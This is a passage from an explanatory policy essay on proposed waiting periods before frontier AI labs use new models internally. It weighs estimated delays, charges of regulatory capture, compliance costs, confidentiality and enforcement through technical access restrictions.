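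The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For Anthropic's version, he estimates about two weeks for the first and four weeks for the second. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume the wait applies to every small improvement. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait, and would prefer to pause AI research altogether.

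### Regulatory capture, cost and secrecy

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gets the government to make or apply rules in its favour. The charge has some merit. An established lab can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer that has just reached the frontier. An agency that depends on the labs for expertise may also come to see risk as they do. And a compulsory wait would place on Anthropic's rivals a burden that only Anthropic bears now.

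Some of the plan's details are evidence against the charge. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small developers would be exempt. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued. A company seeking protection from regulation would more likely ask for the opposite on both points.

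Sacks argued in September that AI companies do not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Anthropic has since shown this by adopting its own wait, postponing training of its next model from November to at least January, and delaying the full internal use of another. But its wait is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. A law that bound all the leading labs would remove some of that pressure, at least within the country that passed it.

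A more practical objection is the amount of work involved. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she complained that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. If every experiment by a few researchers counted as internal use, a lab would spend much of its effort on paperwork for models it soon discards. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line could discourage useful research, but they point out that companies already take these precautions for models they release. If a model will be released on day 60, assessing it on day 0 mostly means doing the same work earlier, though the company has to repeat part of it if the model changes. For models that never leave the lab, all of the work is additional.

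Companies also have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed report could reveal how a lab trains its models, and a list of weaknesses in its safeguards would be valuable to a thief. These are strong reasons not to publish everything, but they carry little weight against confidential inspection. Nuclear regulators in the United States keep inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial plans before testing begins. A similar system for AI would need secure facilities and people who understand what they are shown, both of which are expensive.

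A waiting period would be especially hard to enforce because an engineer who uses a new model to speed up a data-processing tool may be helping to build the model's successor without intending to. After release, customers at a rival lab could use the model the same way. Within one company, the simplest approach would be to deny the new model access to the code and computers used for capability research until the wait ends. The rule would then depend on a technical restriction instead of the engineer's purpose, and an evaluator with employee-like access could test that restriction on day 0.
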